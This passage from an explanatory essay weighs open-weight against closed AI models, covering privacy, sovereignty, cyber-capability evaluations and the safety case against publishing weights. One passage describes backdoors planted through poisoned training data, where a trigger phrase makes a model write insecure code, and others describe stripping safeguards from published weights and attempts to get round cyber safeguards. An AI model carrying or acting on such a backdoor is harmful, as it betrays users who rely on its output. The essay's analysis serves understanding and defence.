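Chen and colleagues ran benchmarks that give this some support. On political neutrality, Qwen3.5-397B scored 51.5 out of 100, Kimi K3 33.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 31.3, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 82.8. But GLM-5.2, which is also Chinese, scored 91.0, so a model's country of origin doesn't reliably predict its politics. American developers make choices of this kind too, and any neutrality score depends on what the test's writers consider neutral.

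People who hold a model's weights can at least try to change what they dislike about it. Chen and colleagues, who work mainly at Thomson Reuters, retrained Qwen3.5-397B and raised its neutrality score from 51.5 to 97.3. The final training run cost under $450,000, but the whole project cost about $40 million, including staff and earlier experiments. An individual can train a small adapter at most. Chen and colleagues concede that they had no control over the data Alibaba had used to train the original model.

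Hidden behaviour is harder to deal with, because the user doesn't know what to look for. A developer, or an outsider who plants text where developers collect training data, can give a model a backdoor, so that it behaves normally until a particular phrase appears and then does something harmful, such as writing insecure code. Zingg and colleagues report that a few poisoned documents can be enough, and that in theory someone could plant a backdoor that is provably undetectable even to people who can inspect the weights.

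Publishing the training data and code as well would not solve this. With ordinary software, anyone can rebuild the program from its code and check that the two copies match. But training a language model twice on the same data gives different weights, and very few organisations could afford to try. Zingg and colleagues conclude that users still have to trust the developer to a significant degree.

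Laptop users often also have to trust whoever quantised their model. They can check that a download is the developer's original file by comparing its hash, a short code calculated from the contents, with the original's. But quantising changes the contents, so this check doesn't work for a version quantised by a third party.

The developer's power over a local user is still weaker than a provider's. A provider can read what a particular person has asked and change the answers that person gets later. A developer makes its choices before release, usually knows nothing about the individual user, and can't change the user's copy afterwards. In Pettit's terms, the developer is less like a master than like the author of an old textbook, who may have misled readers but can no longer interfere with them. A backdoor is the exception, because anyone who knows the trigger phrase can still use it if they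 can get it into the model's input.

Developers also decide whether to publish their next model. Zingg and colleagues use this point to distinguish transparency from sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the digital systems it depends on. Sovereignty requires control over existing systems, and the ability to build new ones or obtain them without depending on one side's goodwill. Openness helps mostly with the first. A country can run a published model indefinitely, but the model will go out of date, and building a successor takes chips, data centres and experts.

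The same distinction applies to cognitive sovereignty, a person's control over the means by which they think. Individuals can keep a model but can't train a leading one. If developers stopped publishing weights, local users would fall further behind each day. Raschka's figures show this on a small scale, with Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind 29 days later.

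Developers could well become less generous. Raffel worries that companies will publish less as training gets more expensive. According to the House Homeland Security Committee report, some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The chairmen have a political interest in stressing this danger, since they want the government to support American alternatives, but it is still a danger for anyone who relies on Chinese developers for the best open models.

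Existing copies would keep working, giving users time to find a replacement. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system could take six months, according to IANS. A customer whose provider withdraws a closed model may get much less time.

### Four ways to use a model

There are two compromises between a closed hosted model and a local one. A provider can host an open-weight model on ordinary servers or in secure enclaves, the sealed-off hardware described earlier.

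| Arrangement | Who can read the prompts | Who can change the model | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, hosted | The provider | The provider | The provider |
| Open-weight, hosted | The provider | The provider, for its own customers | The provider, but customers can go elsewhere for the same model |
| Open-weight, hosted in an enclave | Nobody but the user, if the enclave works | The provider, but customers may be able to check what is running | The provider, but customers can go elsewhere for the same model |
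| Local | The user, and anyone who breaks into the computer | The user | Nobody |

Using an open-weight model through an ordinary hosting provider does not improve privacy, but a customer who suspects that the provider has altered the model can compare its answers with those from another provider. With a closed model, there may be no independent copy to compare against.

Micah Lee recommends Maple AI, which runs open-weight models in enclaves that, according to Lee, prevent the company from spying on conversations. Its paid plan costs $20 a month. Its models include Kimi K3.1 Pro, which needs 1,400 GB of memory, so customers can use that model without owning the hardware to run it.

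A customer who relies on an enclave to protect prompts has to trust the enclave. Zingg and colleagues observe that using enclaves to prove how a developer trained a model only shifts the trust, typically to the company that made the processor. The same is true when an enclave protects prompts. A hardware flaw could expose them, and most customers have no way to look for one.

For most people who want privacy from an AI company, that is a reasonable trade-off, because the alternative is a local model about a year behind the best. It is less suitable for Gladstein's dissident, whose government might block the service or notice that she uses it. A local model would still work if the service were blocked, though it would be less capable of helping her plan the protest.

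## The safety case against publishing weights, and the replies

A person who runs a language model at home mostly affects themselves. The r/LocalLLaMA members who called safeguards paternalistic had a fair point about their own horror stories. But they could run the models only because developers had published the weights, and publication affects everyone. A developer could try selling copies only to people it had checked, but one careless or dishonest buyer could make the weights public.

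The safety objection to publishing weights is that anyone can get them, including people who want to do harm. They can remove the safeguards, and no provider monitors what they ask for. If the model later proves dangerous, the developer can't recall the copies. On this view, above some level of capability, the possible harm to others outweighs the user's interest in controlling the tools they think with.

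Few people dispute the facts about access, safeguards and recall. The disagreement is mostly about how capable a model must be before publishing its weights is too dangerous, and whether any model has reached that level. The safety objection to publishing weights gives nobody a reason to delete a model they already have, since running Qwen on a laptop gives no one else access to anything. Someone could follow the slogan by running any model published so far locally and still oppose publishing a stronger one.

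### Who makes the objection

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made an early and thorough version of this case in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They thought open publication had done more good than harm up to then, and that existing models were arguably not yet capable enough to pose the most extreme risks, such as helping people build biological weapons. But they expected some models to reach that point soon, and argued that developers should not publish those, "at least not initially".

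They also explained why open-source software is a poor precedent. Publishing a program's code usually helps defenders more than attackers, because volunteers find the flaws and users install the fixes. Flaws in a model take longer to study and often have no simple fix. Even when a fix exists, a criminal who benefits from the flaw has no reason to install it.

Official bodies have since adopted much of this reasoning. The International AI Safety Report, quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), warns that nobody can roll back every copy of a published model. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes publishing a model with dangerous capabilities as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". AISI does not oppose open weights in general. It lists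 private hosting and freedom from a provider's changes among their benefits, and some of its own safety research depends on them.

### Cyberattack as a test case

Cyberattack is one of the easier dangers to measure, because researchers can let a model attack a test network without hurting anyone. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that two closed OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed.

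AISI spent five months building this network, called Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. AISI's earlier networks contained a weak path for models to find, but this one had none. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, at a median cost of $429. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

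The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The result does not show that the models could succeed against a company whose security staff were watching, or that a member of the public could get them to attempt an attack. But a criminal with an open-weight model of the same ability could remove its safeguards, so testing without safeguards is a fair guide to what publishing the weights would allow.

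OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, according to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in general ability. If that gap held, an open-weight model would match GPT-6 Astra in early January 2027. On cyber tasks, AISI measured a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, which would put the match between early January and early April.

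Neither gap can safely be used to forecast the next one, because cyber ability has been improving in jumps. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks the best models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI cautioned that the gap it measured did not predict whether open models would repeat the latest jumps.

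The next open-weight model tested, Moonshot's Kimi K3, gave mixed results. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it in July 2026 on The Last Ones, an easier simulated network in which a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table combines the results from CAISI (2026) with earlier ones from AISI.

| Model | Released | Weights | Average steps reached | Full attacks in 10 attempts |
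|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Closed | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Closed | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Open | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Open | 17 | 1 |
| Best closed models at the time of the K3 test | 2026 | Closed | 28.5 | 6 or 7 |

Kimi K3's average progress was about level with that of a closed model five months older. It completed one full attack, only about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. But it did much worse at turning known Chrome flaws into working attacks. The best closed models were able to run arbitrary code in about 20 of 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

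The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain this weakness. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology. If it did, the weakness makes sense, because a closed model that refuses to write attacks produces none for an imitator to learn from. Open models would then trail closed ones by more in cyberattack than in general capability.

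Evidence also suggests that the gap is closing. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a set of long attack tasks on which every publicly tested model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models began solving some of them in early 2026, and Kimi K3 had solved some by the summer. An open-weight model that could solve Zero Energy seems unlikely by January, but one could well appear during 2027.

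### How much publication adds

Defenders of open weights reply that the safety case should rest on marginal risk, the risk that publishing a model adds beyond what already exists without it. A model that explains how to pick a lock adds little risk if a library book explains it too. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made this comparison central to the debate in 2024. They concluded that research at the time was insufficient to establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

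In November 2026 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using programs that let a model run an attack largely by itself, and the NCSC attributed the attacks' low cost to these programs combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The FBI had warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using one of these programs, Artex.

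The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of what it had seen. Supporters of open weights can fairly conclude that these models have not given criminals new kinds of attack. But an attacker who can search thousands of companies cheaply and without tiring does more damage than one who can't, even with old techniques, so the marginal risk is probably already above zero. How much of it comes from open weights is unclear, because the resellers' customers reach models through an API, and the NCSC did not separate that use from the use of open weights.

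Marginal risk also depends on the baseline used for comparison. If each developer compares its new model with the best open-weight model already available, every release adds only a little risk, but many small additions can produce a total that nobody would have accepted in one step. Comparing each model with a world that has no open-weight models avoids this problem but exaggerates what one developer can prevent, since refusing to publish does not remove its rivals' models. A regulator who could bind every developer should consider the total risk, while a developer deciding alone has more reason to consider the risk its own release adds.

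### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Another reply is that the people who protect computers need strong models too. AI already helps them a great deal. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, noted that the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Open weights let a hospital or a small software project use a strong model without sending its private code to anyone.

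Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, nevertheless expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) describes a post in which he argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely. An attacker loses little when an automated attack fails, but an automated defence that makes a mistake may shut down the business it is protecting. Defenders can also get help from closed models, and if they get it first, they have time to repair their systems before attackers have the same ability.

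Researchers have a stronger claim to the weights, because some experiments require looking inside a model or retraining it. Seger and colleagues propose giving selected researchers and auditors deeper access to a closed model under controlled conditions. That would be enough for much of the research, although the company would usually choose who got access. It would not help an ordinary person who wants a model that no company can alter.

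### Whether closed models are any safer

People also misuse closed models, sometimes through the illegal resellers. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still did not refuse about one in twelve. However, OpenAI can watch for repeated attempts, apply tighter limits to suspicious accounts and improve the safeguards later. A developer can do none of these things for copies of published weights.

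A thief could also steal a closed model's weights. Theft by a foreign intelligence service would be serious, but it would give the model to one organisation, which might well keep it secret, while publication gives it to everyone. The risk of theft is a reason to guard the weights better. It supports publishing them only if theft is so likely that criminals will soon have the model anyway, because secrecy would then mainly keep it from honest people.

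Closed developers can also cause harm themselves. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during security tests over the summer of 2026. Keeping weights private protects people outside the company from one another, but it depends on the company being careful.

### The danger of leaving AI to a few companies

The reply closest to the slogan is that keeping strong AI inside a few companies is itself dangerous. If a handful of companies could monitor and influence the AI that a billion people think with, that would harm many people. The safety objection overlooks this harm when it weighs the safety of many against one user's wish for control, which makes the user look selfish. Gladstein's dissident, for example, has a claim to the model for the sake of everyone who would benefit from a freer country.

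Seger and colleagues accept that spreading control over AI is a benefit of openness, and suggest pursuing it through democratic oversight of how companies develop and release models. In a working democracy, such oversight could limit a provider's power over citizens in the way Pettit's theory requires, but it would not help people whose own government is the threat. Publishing weights, however, spreads power less evenly than it may seem to, because a model that needs 1,400 GB of memory mostly empowers other companies, and the developers still decide what to build next.

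Many of the companies that signed the July 2026 open letter in support of open-weight models had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open-weight models run on, and Microsoft rents servers to companies that want to use these models. Anthropic, which had not signed, makes its money from models that customers can't download. These interests don't make either side wrong, but a signature from a company that profits from the policy is weak evidence that the policy is safe.

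The American officials who criticise Chinese open-weight models mostly do so for reasons other than safety. Kratsios objects to copying, and the two House chairmen want the United States to have open models of its own. An American model with the same abilities would be just as useful to a criminal, so replacing Chinese weights with American ones would not answer the safety objection.

### Publishing only weaker models, or publishing later

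A developer could take a middle course and publish only models below some level of dangerous capability. Seger and colleagues recommend testing each model before release, including what it could do if someone retrained it for harm, since its behaviour as released is a poor guide to that.

Such a threshold is hard to set. CAISI and AISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks without help once it had initial access, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. According to TechInformed, Moonshot published the weights under a licence whose extra conditions concern large commercial users and branding. A threshold at Kimi K3's level would have blocked the release of that summer's most capable open-weight model for hacking, but it would also have denied a strong general-purpose model to everyone who used it for other things. A British or American rule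 would not necessarily have bound Moonshot, a Chinese company.

At first, a threshold would have little effect on someone with a laptop, because the models near it are far too big to run at home. But small models have been catching up with the best models from about a year earlier, so a fixed threshold would eventually apply to laptop models too. Local users would then stay at that level while users of hosted models moved ahead.

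Delayed release avoids this by letting the threshold rise. A developer could offer a model through its own servers first and publish the weights once defenders had had time to prepare. AISI already treats the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, although nobody planned the gap. If developers agreed to wait a year after a closed model first showed a dangerous ability before publishing weights with that ability, laptop users would hardly notice, since the models that fit on a laptop are about a year behind anyway. Companies that run the largest open-weight models would lose much more.

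Delaying the release of a model's weights helps only if people use the time to reduce the danger. In a year, software companies can fix flaws that the model could otherwise have exploited. Governments could use the time to stockpile treatments and improve screening, but no comparable fix exists for the human body's vulnerability to a new virus. Delay is therefore a better defense against cyberattacks than against biological weapons.

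### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

For biological weapons, a more promising approach is to publish a model that never learned the dangerous material. Most safeguards are added at the end of training and teach a model to refuse, but they leave its knowledge in place, so a little more training can make it accessible again. O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at the research group EleutherAI and at AISI, tried removing the material from the training data instead.

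Researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on all the data. For the others, a program first searched every document for terms associated with dangerous biology. The strictest filter discarded any document with at least two such terms, about 8 to 9% of the total. A milder filter passed some of the flagged documents to a small language model, which kept those it classified as harmless. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

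O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on harmless questions about related biology to avoid handling real weapons information. The filtered models did far worse on these than the unfiltered one, and on one version of the test they did no better than chance. Their scores on other subjects did not drop noticeably. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtering remained effective through 10,000 training steps, while earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred.

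That is a large improvement on a safeguard that anyone with modest skills can undo, but the protection is not permanent. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone able to run 100 steps of training can probably run many more. They think the harder part would be finding good training material, since even the harmless test collection and its questions cost over $200,000 to make. The filtered models could also use dangerous information from a document they were given, and no combination of defences withstood every attack. The models were small and weak by current standards, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a model like Kimi K3, which might work out the missing facts from others it learned.

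Filtering is also less suited to preventing cyberattacks. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as a willingness to help with harmful requests. Much of what it takes to break into computers is ordinary programming skill, which appears throughout the training data. Removing enough of it to make a model harmless would also make the model useless to the many people who use local models to write code.

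Where filtering does work, it leaves users with more of the control that the slogan's supporters want than a threshold or a delay does. Users get the weights at once, can run them in private and can keep them forever. They give up the knowledge that the developer chose to leave out, which few people would miss if it covered only how to make pathogens more dangerous. But a developer could use the same method to remove information about a massacre or a banned religion from a model's training data, and O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest that users would then find it hard to teach the model what was left out.
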